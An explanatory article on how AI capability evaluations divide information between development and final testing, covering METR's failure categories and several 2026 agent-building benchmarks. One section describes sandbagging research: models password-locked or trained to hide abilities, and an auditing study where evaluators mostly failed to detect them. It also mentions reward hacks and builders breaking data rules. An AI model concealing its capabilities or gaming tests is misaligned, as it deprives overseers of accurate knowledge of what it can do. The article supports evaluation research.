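# Elicitation fairness in AI capability evaluations: what agents may know and use during development and during the final test

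## What is divided between development and evaluation, and why?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Evaluators give the system tasks, record its work and grade the result. Developers and regulators use these tests to decide whether a system is safe to release, and companies use them to judge whether it can automate particular tasks, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025).

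Before an AI system's score counts, someone has to get the system working by writing its instructions, connecting its tools and fixing bugs. Many evaluations therefore have two phases. In the development phase, engineers (or an AI system doing their job) may change the system in response to feedback. In the frozen evaluation phase, nobody may change it, and it works on tasks it has not seen before, without some of the information and access available earlier. The information split is the rule for who may see what in each phase. Elicitation fairness is the question of whether that rule, together with the effort people put in under it, produces a score suited to its intended use.

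### Models, agents and elicitation

A language model by itself turns text into more text. An agent is a model inside a harness (often called a "scaffold"), the code that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. That makes agent scores harder to interpret than model scores. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in a summary of their work on agent evaluation that evaluators struggle to trace a change in an agent's performance to one component.

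Elicitation means getting a model to show the capability it has. The techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating several answers and keeping the best. They also include fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have.

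So a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that its testers failed to bring the ability out, which is called under-elicitation. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, gathered cases from the step-by-step records of agents' runs. In some evaluations, tool errors accounted for more than half the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of software tasks, led evaluators to underestimate the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. In their own case study of τ-Bench Airline, where agents play customer-service staff, they measured how often an agent solves a task in five attempts out of five. They concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had left this measure under-elicited by nearly 50%. A scoring bug is a fault in the test rather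 than a lack of elicitation, but the two can't be told apart from the final score alone. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

Computation is another common cause. Evaluators usually cap the number of text tokens (units of text, often fragments of words) that an agent may use on a task. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI varied that cap and tracked each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. On cybersecurity tasks, one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours at 50 million. When a score is still rising at the cap, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. More computation did not help on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model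 levelled off within its usual budget. Typical caps are low, however. The experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual benchmark defaults. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, draws the strict conclusion that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about one testing configuration.

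### Why the tasks come in separate sets

More elicitation is the obvious fix for under-elicitation, but it introduces a different error. Suppose evaluators rewrite an agent's instructions after every failure on forty tasks, then report its score on the same forty. Nobody can tell from that score whether the agent has improved at that kind of work or only at those tasks.

Evaluators therefore divide the tasks. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI systems improve other agents, uses three sets with no tasks in common. A developer can read the tasks in the visible set, study the record of each run, diagnose failures and build training data. The selection set returns only scores, which the developer uses to choose between candidate agents. The test set stays hidden until the end and supplies the final score.

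The selection set helps expose a candidate that has merely adapted to the visible tasks, since it's hard to tailor an agent to tasks the developer can't read. But the developer still learns something about those tasks from the scores. Twenty equally good candidates will get different selection scores by luck, and the developer will naturally keep the top scorer, whose score will tend to overstate its ability. Only tasks that played no part in any choice avoid this problem. The development–test gap is the score on development tasks minus the score on held-out tasks, and a large gap suggests that the agent has been fitted to the development tasks.

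Splitting the tasks at random isn't always enough. Some benchmarks contain several variants of one underlying problem, and a developer who has studied one variant has partly seen the others too. Xiao and colleagues therefore put all the variants of a scene into the same set.

Machine-learning competitions separated development from evaluation long before anyone tested agents. In the Netflix Prize (2006 to 2009), teams predicted film ratings. A public leaderboard showed their error on one part of the hidden ratings during the contest, and their error on another part, on which they got no feedback, decided the winner. The US standards agency NIST announced a similar programme in July 2026, which tests models on datasets that developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The conventions for language models and agents are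 newer. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluation bodies, includes elicitation experiments as a step in designing an evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### What freezing fixes

Freezing an agent fixes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the harness, and the software environment, meaning the libraries, versions and settings the harness runs on. The environment is easy to forget, but a library update between development and evaluation can break a working agent or repair a broken one unnoticed, and the score then no longer describes what the developer submitted. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) records both the agent and its software environment at the freeze, and its held-out evaluation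 checks that neither has changed.

A frozen agent can still adapt within a task by reading error messages, taking notes and trying a different approach. This adaptation is part of the behaviour being tested, but nobody may revise the agent in response to how the test is going. If the harness has a long-term memory, evaluators also have to decide whether the agent may carry notes from one test task to the next, since an agent that does so is learning during the final test.

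### Who does the developing

In many evaluations, people first develop the agent and then test it. METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of frontier models, wrote guidelines for such evaluations that use a "dev suite" of tasks to improve the agent and a separate suite to score it. The score is evidence about the model, and the evaluators are at fault if their poor development work leaves the model under-elicited.

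In a newer arrangement, the system under test does the development itself. This builder receives a requirement, some development tasks and a budget, and delivers an agent, which the evaluators freeze and score. AgentSWE, a benchmark of this kind, tests whether coding agents can build the agent a customer has described. The score should therefore reflect clumsy development, and evaluators would spoil the measurement if they repaired the delivered agent. They try to keep everything else equal. In AgentSWE, all delivered agents in a task family call the same underlying model through a gateway, a relay run by the evaluators, so that differences in score reflect what the builders contributed.

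This doesn't eliminate under-elicitation, because the builder is also a model in a harness with a limited budget. If the harness is poor or the time is too short, the evaluation will understate what the builder could have made.

### What evaluators can give or withhold

An information split covers tasks, answers, scoring rules, score feedback, documentation, credentials, time and computation, and evaluators can be generous with some of these and strict with others. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tells a builder which development problems its agent solved, but keeps the correct answers in a separate container that the builder cannot open. CoEvoBench's selection-set feedback is more limited and excludes task contents and records of runs.

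A builder that knows the exact scoring rubric can tailor its work to it, and Wang and colleagues withhold theirs. But an agent that doesn't know what counts as success can fail for reasons unrelated to ability. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks: a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the automatic tests look for it at one particular path. A sensible approach is to publish all the grader's requirements but not how it checks them.

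Documentation ranges from a description of the agent's own tools to a full manual for the system it must operate. Both phases need limits on time and computation, but the limits can differ. For example, a builder might have a day to develop an agent that then gets minutes per task.

A credential is a password, key or access token that opens a model, service or dataset. An access token is a string that proves its holder may use something. It is unrelated to text tokens, which measure how much a model reads and writes. Lu and colleagues use both kinds in their experiments. They limit computation by capping the text tokens that builders and their delivered agents may consume. They also protect the test set with a secret access token, which the evaluators place in the builder's container after development has ended. The evaluation service scores an agent on the test tasks only if the request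 includes this secret, so a builder that obtained it early could practise on the final test.

### Three senses of fairness

People who call an evaluation fair may mean any of three things. The first is that it does not understate the model's capability. METR's guidelines aim to estimate what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, because someone who steals, fine-tunes or cleverly prompts the model may well do that work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) separates this upper bound from average performance, and allows a human to step in when an obstacle unrelated to the capability under test, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent.

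Fairness can also mean treating compared models alike, most naturally by giving them identical limits. However, the same limit can affect models differently. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones, so a low shared cap understates the newer models' lead.

Finally, the test should match the conditions of the claim that its score is meant to support. Kirgis and colleagues illustrate this with a tight limit on text tokens. If the benchmark is supposed to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks, a limit that stops the agent early makes the score a bad measure. If it is supposed to measure one model with one harness and one budget, the score is sound, but the result may not carry over to real use.

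In an invented example of how these aims conflict, a wholesaler wants an agent to look up stock and correct orders in a database its staff built years ago. The field names are cryptic, and a status code of 4 means that a customer has cancelled. The evaluators have forty test tasks and two models to compare, and they must decide whether to give the agents the database's 200-page manual.

Giving agents the manual is more realistic. New employees get it, a deployed agent would too, and an agent that fails because it has never learned what a 4 means hasn't shown a lack of ability. Suppose the evaluators try both conditions. Without the manual, model A solves 14 tasks and model B solves 16. With it, A solves 26 and B solves 20, which reverses the ranking. This may be because A can take in the whole manual at once, while B reads it in pieces through a search tool that nobody tuned for B. Both models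 had the same access to the manual, but it is debatable whether they were treated equally. Tuning the tool for B would give B help that A never got.

The manual's appendix contains worked queries for common requests, including eight of the forty test tasks. Model A solved two of those eight without the manual and all eight with it, so half of its twelve-task gain may come from copying. Removing the appendix would keep these answers out of the test, but the wholesaler's deployed agent will have the appendix, and many of its daily requests may be the same common ones. If the evaluation were instead meant to measure what an intruder with a stolen password could do to the database, the run without the manual might be the closer match, unless the password also gives access to a shared drive containing the manual.

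## What may evaluators learn and fix when they develop the agent themselves?

The simplest rule would let evaluators change anything about the agent before the final test and nothing once the test has begun. METR's 2024 guidelines proposed a looser rule that lets evaluators repair certain failures during the final test, because those failures reveal little about the model's ability. The practice described here grew out of these guidelines, and in July 2026 NAAIMES still referred readers to METR's companion protocol for advice on evaluating agents. When it published the guidelines, METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way or checked by experiment that its categories of failure behave as expected, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

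### From basic elicitation to the final test

METR's companion protocol assumes a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. Such a team can't do all the further work that a later user of the model might, so it does some of that work, looks at what still goes wrong, and corrects the score for problems that more work would easily remove. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to cheat by tweaking a model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of its underlying ability, because a team that is trying to improve the model may undo the tweak.

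Evaluators start with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, and they put it in the best harness they have. The harness must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and handle tasks too long for its context (the text it can take in at once). The model should then be at least as good at these basics as earlier models were. A team with several fine-tuned versions or harnesses should use whichever scores highest.

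Next, the evaluators run the agent on the development suite, fix the most important causes of failure and run it again. They can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and either addressed all the major types of failure or fixed the top five and found new types still appearing. METR suggests using its public tasks for development and keeping its non-public tasks for the test. It also advises making extra training tasks, so that engineers can tune the agent on those and use the development suite to check whether the improvement carries over.

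For the final test, METR recommends giving each task a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to have a human do it. An evaluator then reads the record of every run that scored below full marks and works out why. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, of METR, contrasted this kind of protocol with a benchmark, which is usually just a dataset.

### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

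A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability. A bug fix, a little training data or a small change to the harness removes it, and the same fix works on almost any other set of tasks. METR's examples include a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left.

A real failure has no obvious fix, and it's unclear whether more elicitation would help. For example, the model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept or struggle to use information it read earlier in the task.

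A tradeoff is a failure that is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause trouble on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens. Telling it to check less would help on that task but could cause mistakes on tasks that need more care.

| Kind of failure | What evaluators do during development | What they do during the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix or patch every one | Fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count the run as a success |
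| Real | Make a good-faith effort to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Try to fix it, or decide to patch it in both phases | Leave it as a failure, unless they decided earlier to patch it |

METR's detailed steps add an exception: during development, evaluators may also decide to patch a particular real failure in both phases.

Suppose an agent passes 24 of 50 test tasks, or 48%. In four of the 26 failed runs, a harness bug cut off the instructions. The evaluators fix the bug and rerun those four tasks, and the agent passes three, raising the score to 27 out of 50, or 54%. In another 16 failed runs, the model misunderstood the technical problem. The evaluators had tried to correct this during development without success, so all 16 remain failures.

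In the last six runs, the agent used up its budget checking its own work. If the evaluators tried to fix this behavior during development and it has returned, the guidelines count the six runs as failures, and the final score is 54%. If the evaluators decided during development to correct for such failures in scoring, the guidelines let them count all six as successes and report 66%. The score would be 68% if they had also counted the four runs with cut-off instructions as successes instead of rerunning them, which the guidelines allow too.

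Rerunning only the failed tasks after a fix adds a smaller distortion. METR warns that results can vary widely between identical runs. If an agent solves a task half the time, giving it a second attempt whenever it fails raises its chance of passing to 75%, even if the fix did nothing. Evaluators can avoid this by rerunning every task with the repaired harness, including those the agent passed, and using only the new results.

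### General hints and facts about one task

METR counts a failure caused by missing information as spurious if evaluators could fix it by adding the same text to every prompt, such as the current date or an explanation of how the agent's tools work. If the missing information matters only for a particular task, METR counts the failure as real, and evaluators must not fix it.

A general hint helps just as much on unseen tasks, so a later user could add it once and keep the benefit. A fact about one test task helps only on that task, and the evaluators know to supply it only because they have seen the agent fail there. By supplying it, they do part of the work that the task was testing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. It says that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt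 brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself provide the capability. When testing whether a model can translate French words, evaluators may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

A tool failure can count as either a bug or agent underperformance. If a browsing tool fails to display part of one website, METR treats this as underperformance, because evaluators who add special code for each awkward site will end up with an agent fitted to their tasks.

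How general a hint is also depends on the claim the score will support. For a claim about general computer skills, the meaning of status code 4 in the wholesaler's database is a fact about one obscure system. If the claim is only about work on that database, evaluators could reasonably include the same fact in every prompt, because it would help with many of the agent's future tasks.

### Checks on the evaluators

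METR suggests that a third party read the records of the test runs. Every run that counts as a failure needs a summary of what happened and a reason for leaving the problem uncorrected. The problem must be a real failure or a tradeoff, and one of four conditions must also hold: it never appeared during development, the evaluators tried to fix it and couldn't, their fix didn't carry over to the test, or it remained after they had dealt with the five biggest problems.

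Evaluators can also distort a score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. METR says they must not use these choices to lower the total score, and it treats a significantly lower score after exclusions and reruns as evidence of gaming. This makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a developer may prefer a low score to avoid the burdensome precautions a high one would require.

A large gap between development and test scores is another warning sign, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets of tasks. METR recommends also testing a less heavily tuned version of the agent, since fitting an agent too closely to the development tasks can reduce its performance on new ones. Erratic scores also need explaining. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task may be crashing, or reading ambiguous instructions in different ways.

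The rules for removing successes are stricter. A bug may give full marks to a wrong answer, but a developer could also dismiss inconvenient successes as bugs. Evaluators should therefore alter and rerun a task only if its code clearly departs from its specification, or if new human attempts show that it is much easier than they thought. To exclude a task because the model memorised the answer, they need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, and not just a surprisingly high score.

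Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent's performance dramatically. The declaration covers only known approaches that would predictably produce a large gain, so it can still be true if another team tries a hundred strategies and finds one that works. Ideally, METR would have another team test the declaration afterwards by trying to beat the score.

### Who decides what is spurious?

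Even with all these checks, evaluators must still judge whether a failure is real or spurious. In the example above, suppose that in five of the 16 runs with a technical misunderstanding, the agent had forgotten a requirement stated at the start. METR lists difficulty in using earlier information as a real failure. But an evaluator could argue that these failures are spurious because a harness that repeats the requirements every few steps would solve the problem on nearly any task. Counting these five runs as successes would raise the score from 54% to 64%. METR acknowledges that wrong classifications can raise or lower the score.

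METR gives three tests for judging whether evaluators can correct a failure that comes from a model's habits, so the judgement need not be arbitrary. An attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to notice and correct the mistake, evaluators should be able to train a model such as GPT-4 to recognise it, and it should recur mostly in the same direction. For example, evaluators can correct an agent's habit of always underestimating how hard tasks are, but an agent that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the difficulty has poor judgement, which is harder to fix.

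Outsiders can check these classifications if they can see the runs. NIST advises evaluators to share transcripts, or a representative subset if they need to keep the test tasks secret. It cites SWE-bench, a coding benchmark whose published records let community members measure how much a loophole in the tasks' version history had affected the leaderboard.

But a transcript shows only what the agent did, so reviewers still have to guess what it would have done after another week's work on the harness. METR's third-party review also concentrates on runs that count as failures. It may catch a developer who leaves easily fixed problems in place to keep the score low, but it is less likely to catch a vendor who calls too many failures spurious to make a product look capable. The reviewer of a vendor's evaluation should concentrate on the patched runs instead. Publishing the score before and after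 corrections would help in either case, since readers could see how much it depends on the evaluators' judgement.

The procedure is also laborious, as METR admits, and its current process looks simpler. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first run a new model on a small development set, where they choose a harness and make changes to remove spurious failures. They then run it on a larger, separate test set, with six attempts at each task and about a thousand runs in all. They often have to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards, they check whether the agent had enough tokens and look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the test. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers settle the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR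 still separates development from testing and removes spurious failures, but its description doesn't include fine-tuning, separate treatment of tradeoffs or a final declaration.

UK AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments focuses instead on whether a change to the agent has really improved it. Its researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They guard against leaks between training and test data and fix "egregious failures". They report changes that didn't help as well as those that did. The institute does this to avoid duplicated effort, but such a record would also make METR's declaration of no known easy improvements more credible, because readers could see what the team had tried. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms.

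### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

Evaluators rarely learn whether they classified a failure correctly, because they don't know what the model could have done. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could then measure a model's full ability with the password and see how much of that ability each elicitation method recovered without the password.

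Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer teaches the model less. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Demonstrations from a weaker model were less effective, and often left the fine-tuned model far below its full ability. This limitation matters most for very capable models, because evaluators may have nobody who can demonstrate the task well enough.

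The experimenters also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the coding ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely gave a correct answer to reward.

In these experiments, the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators who didn't know which models were sandbagging, or concealing an ability during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three benign, and gave the benign ones odd habits to confuse the other team. The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, it got two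 right.

One sandbagging model, Cedar, had learned to imitate a weaker model so closely that the evaluators found nothing suspicious in its answers. Under METR's categories, its mistakes would look like real failures, and careful evaluators would leave them uncorrected. A reviewer with the full transcripts would probably make the same error, which makes this problem more serious than a disputed classification.

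Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the same evaluation did bring out Cedar's hidden ability. The other sandbagging model, Oak, hid its ability only on a set of hacking tasks. The same method would have exposed it too, but the team ran out of time to set up training on tasks that use tools. Training Oak on other kinds of task barely helped. Benign models sometimes improved too, one by 10 percentage points on a science exam, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That hardly matters to evaluators who only want to know what a model can do, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing sandbagging may be more practical than detecting it.

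METR had anticipated this problem and, in a footnote to its guidelines, suggested but didn't require running the whole evaluation on a password-locked model to check that the lock didn't change the final score. A procedure without fine-tuning might well fail this check.

Later experiments make the choice of method less clear. According to Taylor and colleagues' summary of *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues strengthened the lock with circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing. Fine-tuning could still recover the hidden ability, but steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs, failed. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on locked versions of Mistral, an openly available model.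 On one ordinary password-locked version, accuracy was 58% with five worked examples in the prompt, 57% when the model's answer was started for it, 39% with a lighter form of fine-tuning, and 28% with ordinary fine-tuning. On the circuit-broken counterpart, accuracy was 27% with the five examples and 58% with ordinary fine-tuning.

These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because the locks and demonstrations differed. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on a subject outside the locked ones was not very effective. Still, evaluators who don't know whether or how a model is hiding an ability can't safely rely on a single method. The experiments also don't show how a model would behave if it had developed its own strategy for underperforming. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model's abilities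 might be harder to elicit than those of a model locked with a password.

Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score beyond the ability it was hiding. After fine-tuning on one demonstration, Oak improved by about 35 percentage points on the hacking tasks, compared with only 13 when it was given the password. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. METR rules out giving a model this kind of task-specific information, and says that nobody should fine-tune a model on solutions to test tasks. Evaluators therefore need demonstrations from outside the test set that are still similar enough to bring out the hidden ability. For a model like Oak, which hides one narrow skill, they may have to write these demonstrations themselves.

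## How is information divided when the tested agent does the developing?

People who develop an agent can examine a failed test run and decide not to count it. Evaluators mostly let failures count when the tested agent does the developing, so its score depends heavily on what they told it beforehand. Four benchmarks from 2026 hide the test tasks during development, but they differ in what the tested agent can learn from the other tasks.

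### Right or wrong, problem by problem

In the Meta-Agent Challenge, a builder writes a program that solves problems with the help of a fixed language model. Lu and colleagues express its job as a constrained optimisation problem:

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{Score}(A, D_{\text{test}})$$

subject to

$$\mathrm{Time}_{\text{dev}}(M) \le T_{\text{dev}}, \quad \mathrm{Cost}(M) \le R_{\text{dev}}, \quad \mathrm{Time}_{\text{test}}(A) \le T_{\text{test}}, \quad \mathrm{Cost}(A) \le R_{\text{test}}$$

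Here *M* is the builder, *A* is the agent it delivers, and 𝒜 is the set of all programs that fit the required interface. The *T* terms limit time and the *R* terms limit model calls and text tokens, separately for development and for the test. The builder can't calculate the score it is supposed to maximise, because it has no access to the test set. It has to improve its score on development problems instead, and that improvement may not carry over to the test.

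The builder works in a container, an isolated software environment, with a description of the interface and the documentation for the model its agent will use. When the builder submits a program, the evaluation service runs it in a separate container that holds the answers. The service returns the overall accuracy and a right-or-wrong mark for each problem, and the builder can revise the program and submit it again. After 12 hours, or 24 in the two domains with longer tasks, a script runs the delivered agent on the test set.

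An agent can work out the answers to problems even if it is told only whether each submitted answer is right or wrong. In the mathematics domain, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that answered 0 to every problem, then 1, and so on would reveal all 60 development answers within a thousand submissions. Lu and colleagues count this kind of guessing as cheating, and the answers would not help on the test set.

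How far a design must generalize from development to the test varies by domain. In mathematics, development uses the 2022–2023 papers from an American competition, and the test uses the 2024–2025 papers from the same competition. In science, the builder develops on 591 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and its agent then takes 198 questions from a different exam, GPQA Diamond. In the SWE-bench domain, where agents fix bugs in real software, each phase uses 250 tasks from that benchmark.

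Lu and colleagues ran each of 39 pairings of builder model and domain three times. Only five pairings averaged above the human baseline. The table lists the best builder in each domain.

| Domain | Human baseline | Best builder's average |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME) | 73.3% | 78.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.7% | 57.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 55.5% | 55.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
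| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.7% | 60.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 32.6% | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

Some of the baselines are harder to beat than others. For software repair and command-line work, the baseline figures come from Terminus-2, a harness that human engineers built. In the other three domains, the baseline appears to be a minimal agent with standard prompting, which Lu and colleagues describe as a lower bound. Beating that baseline in mathematics shows that the builder improved on plain prompting, which is a weaker achievement than beating Terminus-2.

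Three runs also give only a rough average. In a third of the pairings, the standard deviation between runs exceeded 10 percentage points, while no baseline varied by more than 5.3 points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 built science agents that scored 56.5%, 58.5% and zero.

More feedback did not clearly help. Lu and colleagues compared final scores with the logs of each development run and found that builders with higher final scores ran for longer and left more time between evaluations. The number of evaluations predicted very little of the final score. These are correlations, so they don't show that a builder would improve if it checked its score less often. A builder with a more ambitious design may need longer to write each version.

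### Detailed failures, then scores alone

CoEvoBench lets the builder change more and study much more. Xiao and colleagues give the builder a bare harness and a small open model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The builder may retrain the model, rewrite the harness or do both. It has 24 hours, four Nvidia H20 processors, and 100 dollars to spend on a larger teacher model. The teacher may produce training data but may not solve evaluation tasks. The builder can use the internet, except for datasets that expose the benchmark's tasks.

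Xiao and colleagues aim for a 1:2:2 ratio of visible, selection and test tasks. AppWorld, where agents operate everyday applications, has 27 visible, 51 selection and 51 test tasks. SWE-bench Verified departs from the ratio, with 40, 200 and 253. A strict split of its 493 tasks would have been about 99, 197 and 197, so the departure mainly leaves the builder with fewer tasks to read.

The builder can inspect the visible tasks, except for the reference solutions and grading tests of the SWE-bench ones. On the selection tasks, it sees only anonymous task numbers and scores. But it can request a score for a single numbered task, as an example command in the SWE-bench instructions shows, so it may find out which hidden tasks its agent passes without learning what those tasks are.

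Selection scores are also noisy. If a candidate solves 20% of 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points over another candidate means little. With AppWorld's 51 selection tasks, the standard error at the same success rate is nearly 6 points.

At the end, the builder nominates one model and harness. If it nominates nothing, the evaluators take the harness in its workspace and the model weights it last selected. They freeze this system and run it on the test set.

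To combine the five domains, Xiao and colleagues compare each builder with two fixed points. In domain *b*, *B<sub>b</sub>* is the score of the initial system and *I<sub>b</sub>* is the score of a reference system, which pairs an instruction-tuned version of the model with a stronger harness. The weight of the domain is:

$$w_b = \frac{1/(I_b - B_b)}{\sum_j 1/(I_j - B_j)}$$

These weights prevent a domain where the reference system gains 98 points from dominating one where it gains 25. Under this weighting, a builder that closes half the gap in every domain also closes half the gap in the overall score.

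Xiao and colleagues ran five builders three times in each domain. The initial system averaged 1.1% on the test tasks and the reference system 37.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 31.2%, closing 83% of the gap between the two systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 24.2%, GLM-5.3 12.2%, Qwen3.8-max 9.4% and Kimi K3 7.9%. These averages include runs that broke the data rules, but the evaluators rescored those runs with the original model weights. On a smaller starting model, Astra again came first among the builders with 18.5%, while the reference system scored 28.7%.

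Scores varied more between systems the same builder developed separately than between repeated tests of the same system. When Xiao and colleagues repeatedly tested the same frozen systems on TB-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Astra's three separately developed systems scored 17.5%, 31.0% and 24.8%.

The two kinds of feedback test whether the builder can work out what went wrong from visible failures and recognise a real improvement from selection scores. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the second skill with Qwen3.8-max, which often chose its submission by scores on the visible tasks, even though its training data came from those tasks. Astra instead retested its finalists on the full selection set before choosing. The two builders differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't show how much Astra gained from using the selection set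 well.

The final score also depends on how good the first design is. In runs that improved on the initial system, the first candidate typically accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. Most of the gain came from changes to the harness. Among systems without a confirmed violation, these changes raised the average from 1.2% to 16.9%, and training the model raised it to 21.8%.

### A written requirement and two examples

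The builder in AgentSWE gets much less practice material but much more written instruction. Wang and colleagues model the benchmark on a customer commissioning software. The written requirement has four parts: what the agent is for, how to launch it and what files it must produce, what the builder may not do, and what resources are available.

One requirement is to build an agent that translates scientific PDFs. The agent must produce a translated PDF, an offline viewer that shows both versions side by side, and a map linking each paragraph to its translation. The documents specify the launch command, the output files, nine functional requirements, and a limit of 600 seconds per case. In one of the two development cases, the agent translates a four-page English document, one page of which is a slightly crooked scan, into Simplified Chinese. One of the six held-out cases is a two-column paper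 to be translated into Japanese, with a paragraph that continues onto the next page.

AgentSWE has 25 tasks. Ten creation tasks start with an empty workspace, and ten editing tasks add features to an existing agent. Each of these 20 tasks has two development cases and six held-out cases. The held-out cases also test parts of the requirement that the development cases leave out. In the other five tasks, the builder improves a working agent's score on an established benchmark, with 10 to 50 development cases.

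The builder works in one continuous session and can submit versions for testing on the development cases. It gets back scores and summarised feedback. For creation tasks, the evaluators freeze the workspace at the end. For editing tasks, they freeze the last accepted submission, so a builder that never submits delivers nothing.

Wang and colleagues call the quantity they want to estimate fidelity:

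$$F(\hat{a}; q) = V(\hat{a}) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}[\mu_q(x, y)]$$

For a delivered agent *â* and requirement *q*, *V* is 1 if the agent meets the basic conditions, such as launching and producing readable output, and 0 if it doesn't. The rest of the formula is the average degree, from 0 to 1, to which the agent's outcome *y* on case *x* satisfies the requirement. The average covers all the cases the requirement implies, of which the held-out cases are a small sample.

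In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues gave one builder zero, two or four development cases on two creation tasks, with three runs per condition. On PDF translation, the average score was 0 out of 100 with no cases, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. On converting documents into editable slides, the averages were 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2. The runs varied too much to show that four cases are worse than two, but having some cases clearly helped.

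It is harder to say why the development cases helped. A case illustrates the requirement and gives the builder feedback on a working version. A builder without cases has neither, so it could fail because the document is unclear or because of a bug that one official test run would have exposed.

### Lessons from past runs

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoAgentBench*, divide information among more parties. They test methods that turn an agent's earlier runs on training tasks into material the agent can use later, such as a library of skills, a store of past cases or an improved prompt. The model, tools and time limits stay the same. A method's score is the average change in the agent's result on the test tasks when the agent has this material.

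Gao and colleagues publish a table of what each party can access. The benchmark's curators have access to everything, including the test answers. They use AI to label the reusable procedures behind each task, such as an efficient way to search a long string, and split the tasks so that each of the 267 test tasks shares at least one labelled procedure with the 528 training tasks. The learning methods have access to the training tasks, the graders' verdicts and the records of their own runs, but not the labels. The agent receives a test task only when it attempts it.

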